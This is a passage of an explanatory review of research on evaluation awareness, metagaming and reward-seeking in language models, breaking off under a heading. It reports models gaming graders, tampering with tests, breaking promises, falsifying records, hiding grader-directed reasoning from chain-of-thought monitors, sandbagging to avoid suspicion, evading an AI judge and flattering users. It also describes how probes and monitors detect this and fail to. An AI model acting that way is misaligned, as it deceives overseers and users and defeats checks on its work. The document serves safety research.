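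A mistaken belief about the evaluator can lower a model's chance of approval. A model that is sure a rater will read its program submits the tidy version. If hidden tests score it instead, the chance of approval is 10% rather than 95%. Awareness adds little when the same evaluator scores everything, because one set of habits suits every task. It matters most when raters, AI judges and automated tests each score part of the work.

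### Why awareness might grow

Cotra describes situational awareness as a spectrum. A computer-controlled video game character is at the bottom and gives no sign of knowing about a world outside the game. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could state that OpenAI had trained it, but it could not reliably predict text about its own design and training. A laboratory mouse may grasp that people control its surroundings, but it has no notion of an experiment. A dog can work out that stealing food is safer when nobody is looking, and schoolchildren draw subtler conclusions about their teachers. An English student who knows the professor's politics and a junior lawyer who knows that drinking with colleagues affects promotion are further along. Cotra expects a model that could do scientific research on its own to understand its situation better than either the student or the lawyer.

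She thinks such a model could work this out without brilliant insight, because its training would be full of evidence. The model would pick up some of it from ratings, and developers would directly teach it that it is an AI system meant to help people, since knowing this makes an assistant more useful. A company that wants its model to do machine-learning research also has to teach it how people design, train and score models like itself. She thinks removing all these clues would remove much of the model's commercial value.

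In her 2023 talk *“Situational Awareness” Makes Measuring Safety Tricky*, Cotra predicted that situational awareness would grow gradually, with no sharp threshold, as models became larger and their training broader. She compared this to arithmetic, where small models had memorised common sums and larger ones had learned something closer to a method for adding. At the time, a model could write working code for OpenAI's programming interface but could not reliably make that code call the model itself.

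An audience member suggested keeping models unsure whether they were in training. Cotra agreed that developers could try, but she doubted that the uncertainty would last. To convince a widely used system in 2025 that it was still 2023, developers would have to hide every sign of how the system had changed the world.

The talk also explains how awareness could help models learn to predict approval from fewer examples. In Cotra's hypothetical case, a model with 10 billion parameters needs tens of thousands of examples before it passes a safety test, one with 100 billion needs a thousand, and one with 10 trillion needs about three. Larger models might be more inclined to behave safely, or they might already understand what testers want and need only a few examples to tell which behaviour to show. The test results would look the same either way. Cotra's reasons show only that models have the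 chance and the incentive to learn about their situation, and measurements are needed to find out how much they have learned.

### The dispute over model size

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* that evaluation awareness rises with model size along a power law. They tested open models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They measured awareness with linear probes, which look for a pattern in a network's internal activity, rather than by asking the models whether they were being tested.

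A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. The researchers started with 203 pairs of prompts that contrast a test with real use. For each layer, they averaged the activations for each kind of prompt and subtracted the real-use average from the test average to get a direction from "real use" to "test". They then measured how far the activations pointed in that direction for 400 other prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, a public benchmark that labels each prompt as a test or as ordinary use.

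AUROC measures how well this separates the two kinds of prompt. It is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt of one kind gets a higher value than a randomly chosen prompt of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0 is also perfect separation, with the labels swapped, so Chaudhary and colleagues measured the distance from 0.5 and kept the best layer of each model.

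In a power law, each doubling of size multiplies that distance by the same factor. The distance can never exceed 0.5, so this growth must eventually stop, and the curve can't be used to forecast very far ahead.

*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026), a workshop paper, found no such law within model families. Manek applied much the same method to 11 models from three families. He also asked each model directly whether each of the 400 prompts came from a test or from real use, where guessing would be right half the time.

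| Model | Parameters | Best AUROC | Right when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.711 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 billion | 0.791 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 0.754 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.660 | 61.0% |
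| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 0.586 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 0.873 | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 0.694 | 51.5% |

Some of Qwen's variation may be noise, since a standard formula gives an uncertainty of about ±0.05 for 400 prompts. Gemma's fall from 0.756 to 0.586 is too large to be noise.

The two studies contradict each other less than their titles suggest. They agree on Qwen 2.5, the only model family in both, where Chaudhary and colleagues also found no increase with size. They left Qwen out of their main analysis, citing its unusual pattern across layers and reports that its training data had included benchmark questions. They count 15 models but name only ten outside Qwen, so the total may include some that the curve leaves out.

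Dropping a family partly because it looks unusual makes the remaining curve smoother than the evidence warrants. Manek checked the suspicion about training data in two ways. He gave the models the first 60% of a question to complete, and none came close to reproducing the rest. He also found that the models predicted the text of these questions less accurately than the text of similar ones. Memorised text should have been easier to predict. The models may still have read a lot about AI testing in general.

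The Gemma results are harder to reconcile. Chaudhary and colleagues tested five sizes of Gemma 3, so Manek's complaint that earlier work covered only one or two sizes per family doesn't apply there. Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 may differ, and the scoring may too. Manek reports the highest AUROC over all layers. If he did not first reverse the scores below 0.5, he would have missed a layer at 0.20, which Chaudhary and colleagues would count as a strong signal. Formatting also affects the score. When Chaudhary and colleagues wrapped the same prompts for one model in three chat formats, the developer's own format gave a much higher score than the other two.

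It is also questionable how much of this is awareness. A probe can detect information about the prompt in the network even if the model doesn't use it. The smallest Llama had the highest AUROC, but when asked, it did no better than guessing and gave a usable reply to only 60% of the prompts.

In larger models the strongest signal also tended to come from earlier layers. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, Manek found it in the input to the first of 48 layers. At that point the network has looked up each token but has not yet combined any of them, so the probe can only be responding to which words and symbols occur in the prompt. Benchmark questions have a recognisable vocabulary and format, and a probe that detects these is a poor guide to whether a model understands that it is being judged.

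### Metagaming during the training of o3

Researchers can also read a reasoning model's chain of thought, the long text it writes before answering. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined chains of thought from OpenAI's reasoning model o3 during reinforcement learning to improve its capabilities, before any safety training. They gave successive versions of the model the same tests and used an automated monitor to flag metagaming, which is reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario.

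Some of the tests were hard engineering problems, and others were alignment tests, which give a model a reason to misbehave and record whether it does. The model remarked that it might be in an alignment test in 2% of its runs on those tests at the start of the period and in 20.6% by the end, even though the training had included no alignment tests. It never made such remarks on the engineering problems, so it was not making them indiscriminately. Metagaming in the broader sense increased on both kinds of test.

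In a test where the model has a motive to falsify records, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so the model wasn't just mentioning more of everything because it was thinking for longer. The increase also depended on what was at stake. In another test, researchers told the model that it was being evaluated and that a score above a certain threshold would block its release. Talk of the evaluation increased over training, but not when the researchers changed the instructions so that a score *below* the threshold would block release.

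The model also began to write more about reward, and sometimes searched its working environment for a grader. It came to use words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whoever might be checking. The researchers needed extensive manual reading to notice this, and a search for obvious terms like "test" or "grader" would have missed part of the increase.

In a footnote to the version of the post that OpenAI published, Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that the model did not become significantly better at telling tests from real use when they asked it afterwards. Training seems to have made it think about the grader more often without making it much better at recognising one. A model that thinks about its evaluator more often has more chances to use what it knows, but its forecasts may not be more accurate. Comparing a model's forecasts of verdicts with and without information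 about who was judging would directly test whether situational awareness improves approval prediction, but none of these studies made that comparison.

The footnotes also give a reason to be careful with probes. The researchers pushed the model's activations along several "test versus real use" directions and got mixed results, with pushes towards either end removing the bad behaviour in some tests. They concluded that this contrast is probably the wrong one for this model, which often used "evaluation" and "training" interchangeably and seemed to focus more on whether anything would check its work.

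### Wrong guesses and ordinary interpretation

A model can be metagaming even if it is wrong about its grader, and the transcripts contain many doubtful guesses. The model used the name "Redwood", apparently from the AI safety group Redwood Research, for almost anything connected with testing or deception. Across five alignment tests, it wrote that name more often than "OpenAI". In another case, it speculated that the scoring program might look for particular keywords. A model can also recognise an alignment test but misjudge what the test rewards, such as by thinking it should follow every instruction when the testers want it to refuse a dangerous one.

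Schoen and Nitishinskaya do not report how often the guesses were wrong. Each wrong guess is a mistake about q in the example of the two programs, or about the approval rates in its table. An increase in metagaming therefore doesn't necessarily mean an equal increase in the ability to predict approval.

A critic of the post argued that much of what it calls metagaming is ordinary interpretation. Judging that some reasoning lies "outside the story of the task" requires knowing where the story ends, and only the person who wrote the prompt knows that. A pupil who wonders what a teacher means by an exam question is trying to answer it well. The critic's main example is a transcript in which the prompt asks the model whether a piece of text is part of a process by which its developers oversee it. The model puzzles over the wording and tries to remember which dataset the question came from. It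 is hard to see how it could have answered without thinking about who would ask this.

One of the post's authors replied that they had chosen this transcript to show how tangled the reasoning can get, and that others are clearer. In one, a model told not to use code for a calculation considers using it anyway, then decides against it because someone might see, though the task never mentions monitoring. But the author agreed that the concept needs a better definition, and has since compared extracting a single motive from these texts to reading tea leaves. The post says that metagaming is not harmful in itself and that the chain of thought often does not reveal why the model acted as it did.

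The criticism makes the absolute percentages less meaningful, because a monitor with a different standard would have flagged more or fewer runs. It affects the trend less, because the researchers compared versions of one model on the same tests. Whether the reasoning is innocent matters little for approval prediction, because a model that works out who wrote a question and what they would accept as a good answer is gathering the information it needs to predict their verdict.

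### When a model stops mentioning the test

After the part of training that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied, o3 went through further training, including alignment training, before its release. The effect of this later training on metagaming varied greatly between tests.

| Alignment test | Runs with metagaming, before → at release | Runs with bad behaviour, before → at release |
|---|---|---|
| An impossible programming task that the model may falsely claim to have finished | 62.1% → 58.3% | not given |
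| Questions on which a high score would block the model's release | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Records that the model has a motive to falsify | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

The last row may show a success for alignment training, in which the model learned to keep honest records for the right reasons and stopped thinking about the grader because it no longer needed to. The model may instead have learned to leave such thoughts out of its chain of thought. The researchers say they cannot yet tell which happened.

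A simple product shows why the figure alone can't settle it:

share of runs that mention the grader = share in which the model takes the grader into account × share of those in which it writes this down.

If the model mentions the grader every time it considers it, a mention rate of 2.7% means that it considered the grader in 2.7% of runs. If it still considered the grader in 54.9% of runs, which was the earlier mention rate, then it wrote this down about one time in twenty. A model might also stop mentioning its evaluator for harmless reasons, such as no longer needing to spell out a familiar consideration.

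Metagaming rarely appears in what models write during everyday use. The researchers confirmed it in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample from ChatGPT. The two rates are not comparable because the models differ. The model did not show awareness that it was in real use in any of the confirmed cases. Both rates are minimums, since the researchers reviewed only what an earlier check had flagged. Low rates are also unsurprising if metagaming depends on the task. One of the researchers reported seeing almost no such reasoning on very simple programming exercises or single open-ended questions, but a lot of it on hard programming tasks with hidden tests.

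Reports on newer models raise the same problem of interpretation. Sol is the most capable of the models introduced in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, Apollo Research found that Sol stated far less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, that it was being tested, and OpenAI warned that this might have a worrying explanation. But Forkast, a trade publication, reports that OpenAI itself measured more written metagaming in Sol than in GPT-5.5.

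Both findings could be true. Apollo's finding concerns statements about being tested, whereas metagaming covers any reasoning about outside feedback or oversight. OpenAI also measured metagaming on training tasks as well as tests. The two measures had already diverged in o3, which never mentioned alignment testing while solving engineering problems but metagamed more and more on them. Forkast also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute saw Sol anticipate how it might be monitored and take more sophisticated steps than GPT-5.5 to avoid the checks. That would be odd if Sol had become less aware of its evaluators, although a second-hand summary is weak evidence.

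Probes could in principle detect awareness that a model does not state. But Manek's results show that a probe can give a high score for a model that fails to recognise tests when asked. Schoen and Nitishinskaya plan to check detection methods against cases in which the model still states its reasoning openly. They advise against simply penalising such statements in training, because the model might learn to avoid detection instead of changing how it reasons.

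## Do models act on what they believe their grader rewards?

The rise in o3's metagaming doesn't show whether the model acted on what it believed about its grader. A model might work out that its grader rewards short answers, but give a short answer only because the question was simple. A model can also aim its actions at a grader without mentioning one. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of o3 on tests designed to provoke reward-seeking. The models wrote about a grader in 30 to 32% of runs but took final actions aimed at a grader in 39 to 42%. The researchers therefore changed what a model believed about its grader and measured how much its behaviour changed.

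### Planting a belief

The simplest way to change the belief is to state the grader's preference in the prompt, which sometimes works. When the researchers asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number and added a stray block of data in which a grader rewarded even ones, the model answered 4. But a capable model may suspect a test. GPT-5.5 did so when a grader and a user wanted different things, and wrote the code that the user preferred. Another model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. In the results, this model would look loyal to users even though it was seeking its grader's approval.

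The researchers instead used synthetic document finetuning. They had a language model write about 4,600 documents for each belief, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, all set in a world where the belief is true. They then trained the model under study to predict the text of these documents, much as in pretraining. They designed the documents to describe what the grader rewards without showing AI models complying, because the model could imitate such examples.

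Most of the planted beliefs concern programming style, where neither option is better. One choice is between building a Python list in a single expression, called a comprehension, and building it step by step in a loop. The other two are between single and double quotation marks and between two ways of handling errors.

Planting one belief at a time gave misleading results. In an early attempt, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and started writing comprehensions. Similarly, a model that only wants to help users might read that the grader rewards comprehensions and infer that users like them too. The researchers therefore paired each belief about the grader's preference with a belief that users of AI coding assistants or OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite, or that a fictional EU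 regulation required it. They included the regulation as a control because a model has little reason to care about it when writing code.

### The grader gap

The measurement uses two copies of the same model. One copy learns that the grader G prefers some feature f, such as comprehensions, and that the opposing authority D prefers its opposite. The other copy learns the reverse. Both then do the same programming tasks, and the researchers count how often f appears:

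grader gap = rate of f (G prefers f, D prefers the opposite) − rate of f (G prefers the opposite, D prefers f).

The rates in this example are invented.

| Model | Comprehensions when the grader prefers them and users prefer loops | Comprehensions when the grader prefers loops and users prefer comprehensions | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows its own taste | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| Leans towards the grader | 70% | 30% | +40 points |
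| Leans towards users | 30% | 70% | −40 points |

The subtraction removes the model's own taste. It also removes the effect of reading so much about comprehensions, because both copies read a similar amount about them. The remaining gap reflects the relative influence of the two authorities, so a gap of zero can mean that the model ignores both or that it gives them equal weight.

Differences in percentage points can mislead when a rate is close to 0% or 100%, because it has little room to change. For comparisons across tasks, the researchers therefore convert each rate p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), before subtracting. The gap in the second row of the table is about 1.7 in log-odds. If a model's rates are 99% and 90%, the gap is only 9 points, but its odds of writing a comprehension differ elevenfold between the two copies. That is a gap of about 2.4 in log-odds.

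The grader gap is a poor measure of how well a model predicts approval, because the model gets the information about its grader from the documents instead of having to work it out.

### Models with known loyalties

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models they had trained to follow a particular authority, because nobody knows in advance which authority an ordinary model follows. They instructed gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to act for one authority in tasks where authorities disagreed, and kept the runs in which it did so. They then removed the instruction from the model's written reasoning and trained a fresh copy of the model on the edited runs. This produced one model that pleased users, one that pleased the grader and one that pleased OpenAI's leadership.

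On short Python tasks, the gap favoured the authority each of the three models was trained to please. When choosing between comprehensions and loops, the grader-pleasing model favoured the grader over users by 81 points. On three other coding tests, the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers think this is mainly because it had learned to favour its authority less well than the other models had. The original gpt-oss-120b had also leaned towards the grader before any of this training, and the user-pleasing model had moved towards users from that starting point. Differences between the documents, such as how believable they are, could also favour one authority in every measurement, so changes in the gap are better evidence than its absolute size.

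The second check used models that the researchers had not trained themselves. Redwood Research had trained two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, by rewarding them whenever their programs passed automated tests, without checking how they passed. Both learned to tamper with the tests. The table shows the grader gap for comprehensions on short Python tasks, averaged over the three opposing authorities.

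| Model | Original | After training that led it to reward-hack |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The planted documents never mention tampering with tests, so a narrow habit of tampering can't explain why these models started to follow a grader's preferences in programming style. The training seems to have taught them something more general about satisfying whatever scores them. Redwood already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b learned to reward hack more strongly than Kimi K2.5, which fits its larger increase. The pattern held on most of the other coding tests, and the main exception was Kimi K2.5's results on one of them.

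### How the gap changed during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then measured the gap at four checkpoints of o3 (versions saved at different points in training). All four come from reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of authorities and two directions. They averaged the results over 14 coding tests. Ten of the tests included a moral problem, such as whether to falsify a compliance report, but the researchers scored only the code's style.

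On average, the gap between the grader and each of the other three authorities (users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law) grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest. The gaps among those three stayed comparatively flat and near zero. The grader gaps grew most clearly on the short Python tasks and on a test about broken promises. They grew less on a set of programming exercises and on ethical dilemmas, where some pairs showed no clear increase.

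The increase might occur because later checkpoints absorb the documents better, or think for longer and so recall more of what they read. The flat gaps between the other authorities don't fully rule this out. If an early checkpoint already slightly favoured the grader and had no preference among the rest, better recall would widen only the gaps that involve the grader. The researchers examined this and several other explanations separately and found that none adequately explained the increase.

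### Honesty that depends on the grader

Programming style is harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment to test honesty instead. One copy of each model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. The models were then given a programming task that required a restricted tool, and to get the access they needed, they had to promise a supervisor that they would never use the tool.

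| Checkpoint | Breaks the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Breaks the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing barely changed its behaviour. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made it keep its promise in most runs, and in that condition it was more honest than the early checkpoint. Reward-seeking is therefore a problem mainly when the grader rewards the wrong behaviour or the model is mistaken about what the grader rewards.

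A second test pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports. Again, the early checkpoint behaved much the same under both beliefs, but the late checkpoint's behaviour changed a great deal between them. In one run of the promise test, the late checkpoint recalled the leadership's rule against deception, but concluded that the grader wouldn't pass an honest refusal because the automated tests would fail. It then made the promise and broke it. The researchers chose this run as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the model reasons this explicitly.

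These results come from a single training run, and they don't show how much of the tendency remained in the o3 that OpenAI released after safety training. Most of the tasks were short and simple. The planted beliefs are artificial, and the models often failed to recall them on more complex tasks, so a small gap may mean the belief never came up. The researchers needed many attempts to find documents and training settings that worked, and they warn that a zero gap in a new model could just mean the settings don't suit it. A more capable model might also notice that someone had tampered with its beliefs.

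Random variation is probably a minor problem. Each reported rate comes from a single trained copy, but when the researchers trained a smaller model five times on overlapping samples of documents, its final rate of comprehensions varied only from 82% to 86%.

### Exploiting biases known only from reading

Telling a model what its grader likes can also show whether the model learns a general strategy or a list of separate habits. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on documents about systematic biases in reward models, then trained it to exploit most of those biases and to hide that it was doing so. They held some back, so the model had read about them but had never earned reward for exploiting them.

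The model carried the strategy over to new biases. Højmark and colleagues describe this as models generalising from beliefs about reward models to the matching behaviour. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports a related test, in which the model reads several news articles, one of which mentions a new preference, such as for bullet points, and then answers a question about another article. The article that mentions the preference attributes it either to reward models or to someone irrelevant, such as a mathematician. In Anthropic's model, a version of Claude Haiku, the gap between how often it followed the two kinds of preference grew by 11 percentage points over training.

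Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the experiment in December 2025 with Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. The documents described 52 biases of reward models, many of them absurd, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, or for numbers with unnecessary decimal places. The researchers rewarded the model for exploiting 46 of the biases and held back five. They seem to have used the last one, a supposed penalty for admitting that flaws in training affect a model's behaviour, to teach concealment in a later stage.

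Whether the strategy spread to the five held-back biases depended on the type of training. After direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, the model exploited those biases noticeably more than before. When the researchers trained it only on the high-scoring responses, it exploited them less than it had after just reading the documents. The researchers suspect that a flaw in their data caused this drop. They had tried to remove every example in which a held-back bias could apply, but they probably missed some in which the response ignored the bias. Training only on high-scoring responses would then teach the model to ignore it too. Comparing pairs avoids this problem because usually neither response exploits a held-back bias.

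The test with news articles gave a much weaker result for Llama. It followed the preferences of reward models only slightly more than those of others, and the uncertainty ranges largely overlapped. The replication therefore supports the claim that a model can exploit biases it learned about in training, but gives little evidence that it will do the same with a preference it has just encountered.

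Trial and error alone can't explain why the model exploited the five held-back biases, because it had never been rewarded for exploiting them. The model must have connected what it had read about reward models with what had been rewarded elsewhere. But the researchers deliberately trained for this outcome, generating many of the training responses by instructing a model to maximise its reward model's score. The experiment therefore shows that a disposition to exploit the reward model can generalise once a model has it, but not how often ordinary training produces that disposition.

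A model's denial that it is exploiting its grader is weak evidence that it isn't. Before the concealment training, an automated interviewer could get the Llama model to admit to exploiting reward models. Afterwards the model almost never admitted it, even when the interviewer knew about the biases, but it exploited those biases as much as before. Marks and colleagues had four teams investigate their model without telling them its objective, and three teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (2026). *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that success relied heavily on access to samples of the training data, and that the team without this access failed.

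### Grader awareness in Anthropic's newer models

Anthropic has also looked for signs of such a disposition in models it trained for release. Its *System Card* (May 2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a report on the testing of the new model, describes the model's growing tendency to speculate about graders as the most concerning trend of its training. In an automated review of several hundred thousand transcripts, about 0.1% of training episodes contained speculation about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. In some of these episodes, the model chose what to submit by guessing what a hidden test would catch. In others, it gave an answer that its own reasoning had shown to be wrong.

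Opus 4.8 probably took its grader into account more often than its written reasoning shows. Højmark and colleagues cite another Anthropic result, in which a monitor that reads the network's activations detected grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes. That figure isn't directly comparable with the percentage from the written reasoning, because it includes episodes in which the model may only have represented that a grader exists.

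Anthropic found no increase in bad outward behaviour alongside this trend, and Opus 4.8 made fewer misleading claims about its own success than earlier models. These results are reassuring about ordinary use but less so about reward-seeking, because a model that is good at satisfying graders would also do well on behavioural tests. Another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, reviewed a draft of the assessment and noted that no test specifically checked for training-gaming. Anthropic agreed that better measurements would be desirable.

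Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, describes a tool that translates the network's activations into short phrases. The researchers used it to distinguish nominal awareness, in which the model represents that a grader exists, from exploitative awareness, in which it considers how the grader will interpret its actions. The tool's output can be made up, so they also checked it with linear probes, which gave broadly similar results.

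Most of the awareness was nominal, and the model hardly ever put either kind into words. Exploitative awareness occurred almost only in coding tasks that Anthropic had already classed as prone to exploiting AI judges. In those tasks, both kinds became more common over training, but nominal awareness increased more. A monitor that read only the chain of thought also detected an increase, but it flagged far fewer episodes.

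To test whether this awareness affects behaviour, the researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader. The model then showed fewer of some habits of style and presentation that the graders had encouraged, and Højmark and colleagues report that it also earned less reward. Anthropic saw no serious increase in misaligned behaviour. Of all the evidence on recent models, this comes closest to showing that ordinary training can produce a model that earns approval partly by taking its grader into account, though the effects were mostly superficial. Anthropic ran these analyses on a different version of the model from the one it released. It also found the representation less active in settings that resemble real use, which suggests that some habits learned for a grader may not carry over to users.

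Single incidents have been more dramatic. Højmark and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score would look suspicious to anyone who checked. Anthropic caught Opus 4.8 trying to get past an AI judge by controlling what the judge would see, after the model concluded that the judge was wrong to reject its work. METR reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. Investigators pick out such cases because they are striking, so they show how models sometimes act on beliefs about an evaluator, but not how often.

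## Do memory and personalization give a model a forecast of each user's approval?

In ordinary training, a model knows almost nothing about the rater who will score a given answer, so it can exploit only the mistakes that raters tend to share. A chatbot's users, by contrast, reveal who they are in their messages, and they also evaluate the model when they press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that this makes users' ratings easier to game than those of paid annotators. Many assistants now also remember users from one conversation to the next. Models clearly change their answers based on what they know about a user, but most of the evidence suggests that they have a crude habit of agreeing with users rather than an ability to predict accurately what a particular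 person will approve.

### Where the information comes from

A model can infer a good deal about a user from the conversations in its context. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 US college students use GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks for whatever they would normally ask a chatbot. GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 then guessed each student's politics from those conversations. The students judged GPT-4.1 Mini's guesses somewhat accurate in 71% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 45%.

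The model loses this information when the conversation ends, unless a memory system keeps it. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which the system extracts short statements from a conversation, stores them, and inserts them into the prompt of a new conversation. Some assistants write such notes themselves. A stored profile is a summary of a user's traits and preferences that the system compiles from many conversations.

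Training on users' ratings changes the model's weights instead. The weights can encode a rule such as "agree with people who seem dependent", though they don't store a record of any one user. Information in the conversation, the notes or the profile then determines when the model applies the rule.

| Source | What the model learns about the user | Where the information is | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
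| Present conversation | Views, moods and traits that the user states or reveals | The prompt | Answers in this conversation |
| Notes between sessions | Separate facts, wishes and claims | A file or database outside the model | Answers in later conversations |
| Stored profile | A general picture of the user | A file or database outside the model | Answers in later conversations |
| Training on ratings | What recognisable types of user approve | The weights | Answers to all users |

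Notes and profiles can also affect training if a developer trains on conversations that contain them. Williams and colleagues warn that a model could then learn harmful behaviour from a user's ratings and show it only when that user's profile is present.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to put agreement with its user ahead of accuracy. Jain and colleagues distinguish agreement sycophancy, in which the model flatters users or approves of what they did, from perspective sycophancy, in which it presents a subject from the user's point of view.

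The test for agreement sycophancy used ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong. The table shows how often replies were sycophantic when the model had no information about the user, and the estimated change when it was given a student's conversations or a profile based on them.

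| Model | No information | With conversations | With profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

Some of this effect occurs even when the model knows nothing about the user. Unrelated conversations that revealed nothing about any student raised the rate by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 points for Gemini. The profiles also came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that such instructions matter more than the information about the user.

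Perspective sycophancy looks more like the result of a forecast. The students rated how closely explanations of US policy matched their own views, on a four-point scale. Giving the model their conversations raised these ratings, by about a quarter to half a point, only when the model had correctly inferred the student's politics.

Memory notes still strongly affect newer models' answers. Bensal and colleagues generated conversations in which a user defends a mistaken belief, then asked models a related question. They measured how often a model switched from an answer it otherwise got right to the one that matched the user's belief. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched in 5.7% of cases when it saw the whole earlier conversation, but in 18% to 41% when it saw only the notes from one of three commercial memory systems. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 1.6% to 40.2% with one of these systems.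 On science and medical questions, GPT-5.2's rate stayed below 4%. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) reports a larger effect on factual questions for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose sycophancy rate rose from 24.3% to 52.3% when researchers added a misleading memory.

Bensal and colleagues mainly blame the step that extracts the notes, which often keeps the user's belief and drops the assistant's objections. With one system, the rate on moral questions was 42% even when the assistant had argued against the belief, but 7% when the user had admitted the mistake.

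Models that follow such notes seem to treat them partly as evidence about the answer, and may not be trying to please anyone. When the notes recorded a correct belief, models corrected their answers to 72% to 87% of the moral questions they had at first got wrong. This explanation doesn't fit every case. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) cites studies of theorem proving and finance in which models reasoned correctly but still changed their final answer to match the user.

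### When a request for kindness becomes a rule

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested notes that a model wrote about the user after conversations in which the user had made no mistake. In some conversations, the user described a painful event, such as losing a pet, and asked for kindness. In others, the user described a setback, such as a failed exam, that careless feedback had caused, and complained that people had offered reassurance instead of corrections. In a new session, the model read the note and judged work that the user claimed to have written.

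| Judgment | Model | Without note | With note |
|---|---|---|---|
| *After a request for kindness* | | | |
| Misses an error in the user's mathematics | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 29% |
| Misses a fallacy in the user's argument | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21% | 26% |
| Prefers the user's poem, although it is the weaker one | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21% | 55% |
| *After a complaint about careless feedback* | | | |
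| Claims to find a flaw in a sound argument | Claude Opus 4.7 | about 1% | 60% |
| Prefers the user's poem when it is the stronger one | Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | 24% |

Across five Claude models, the kindness notes significantly shifted judgments in the user's favour in 14 of 20 comparisons, and the notes about careless feedback shifted them against the user in all 15. When the models graded solutions to mathematical olympiad problems from 0 to 3, Opus 4.7 graded flawed proofs 0.18 higher on average with kindness notes, and Opus 4.8 graded strong proofs 0.21 lower with notes about careless feedback. A kindness note raised the share of pairs in which GPT-5.6 preferred the user's weaker poem from 65% to 93%, but notes about careless feedback made it only slightly harsher.

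These judgments are poor forecasts of approval. Someone who wants comfort after losing a pet probably doesn't want to hear that a wrong proof is right, and a student who failed because nobody corrected her doesn't need invented flaws. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models applied a wish outside the situation in which the user had expressed it. About half of the kindness notes and 92% of the others contained an explicit rule for judging the user's work.

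The same thing happened in another experiment, where nobody's feelings were at stake. Models first worked through ten sessions in which the right fix was to update an outdated software test. With the notes from these sessions, Opus 4.8 cheated on 74% of impossible programming tasks, up from 29%. Claude Fable 5, the strongest model tested, hardly changed (18% to 19%). But its greater capability did not always protect it. After reading notes about careless feedback, it claimed to find flaws in 54% of sound arguments.

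### Training on users' ratings

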